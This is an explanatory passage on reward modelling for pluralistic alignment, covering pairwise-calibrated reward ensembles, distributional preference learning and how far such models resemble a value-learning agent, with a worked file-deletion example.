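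*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses an ensemble of reward models to represent disagreement among raters rather than uncertainty from scarce data. Each model has a weight and represents one consistent point of view. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that score the first higher equals the share of raters who prefer it.

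In the example with a, b and c, two reward models weighted one half each reproduce all three votes. One scores the responses 10, 9 and 5, and the other scores them 1, 0 and 5. DPL can reproduce these votes only by misplacing the spread. The two reward models still work when we add the fourth response.

Halpern and colleagues build an ensemble by training one reward model on the vote shares, training the next on the remaining error, and adjusting the weights after each addition. They tested this on four datasets with ensembles of up to eight models. On new prompts, two to four models were enough to predict the vote shares more accurately than any single reward model could if all its votes went to the response it preferred.

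A model that always predicts 100% for the majority's response is a fairly weak baseline. On a pair that splits 70/30, its squared error is 0.09, while a Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of 0.85 predicts 70%. An ensemble of reward models has a clearer advantage after policy training, because a policy that follows one reward closely almost always gives the majority's response. With an ensemble, developers can train one policy for each reward model and let users choose between them, show several answers, or pick a policy at random in proportion to its weight.

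The models in an ensemble don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people. Many different ensembles fit the same vote shares, and Halpern and colleagues aim only to find one of them. A developer who named each model, for example "prefers caution", would be describing the fit, not a known part of the population.

### Does this bring a reward model closer to a value-learning agent?

A value-learning agent assigns probabilities to whole objectives and revises them as evidence comes in. DPL looks similar because it replaces each response's single score with a distribution. If the hidden context is who the user is, and the users resemble the raters, that distribution could also describe how uncertain a chatbot should be about a new user's utility for a response.

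DPL gives each response a separate distribution and doesn't represent how the responses are related. When an agent learns that a user likes one short answer, it should update its estimate of how much they will like another, but separate distributions don't support that inference. The distributions are also fixed once training ends. Part of their width can come from careless raters, and that part doesn't give the agent a reason to ask the user a question.

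In the earlier shared-drive example, deleting the old files wins 80% of the votes. If leaving them alone has a fixed utility of 0, the mean-and-variance version gives deletion a mean of 0.84σ and a 0.01 quantile of −1.49σ. The assistant deletes the files if it chooses by the mean, but never deletes them if it chooses by the quantile. Asking the user first was the best option, but neither score includes the benefit of acting on the answer. The quantile is also a single fixed number for each response, so a policy trained on it learns the same way as under ordinary RLHF.

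Models that represent the context are closer to a value-learning agent. In a low-rank model, each possible list of weights is a complete objective, and the spread of weights among raters can serve as the agent's starting probabilities. Each choice by the user would then update the agent's beliefs about every response at once. The system would also have to plan, asking a question when the answer is likely to improve what it does next. It would still interpret the user's choices through the Bradley–Terry formula, so a user who overlooked a wrong dosage would teach it that the dosage didn't matter.
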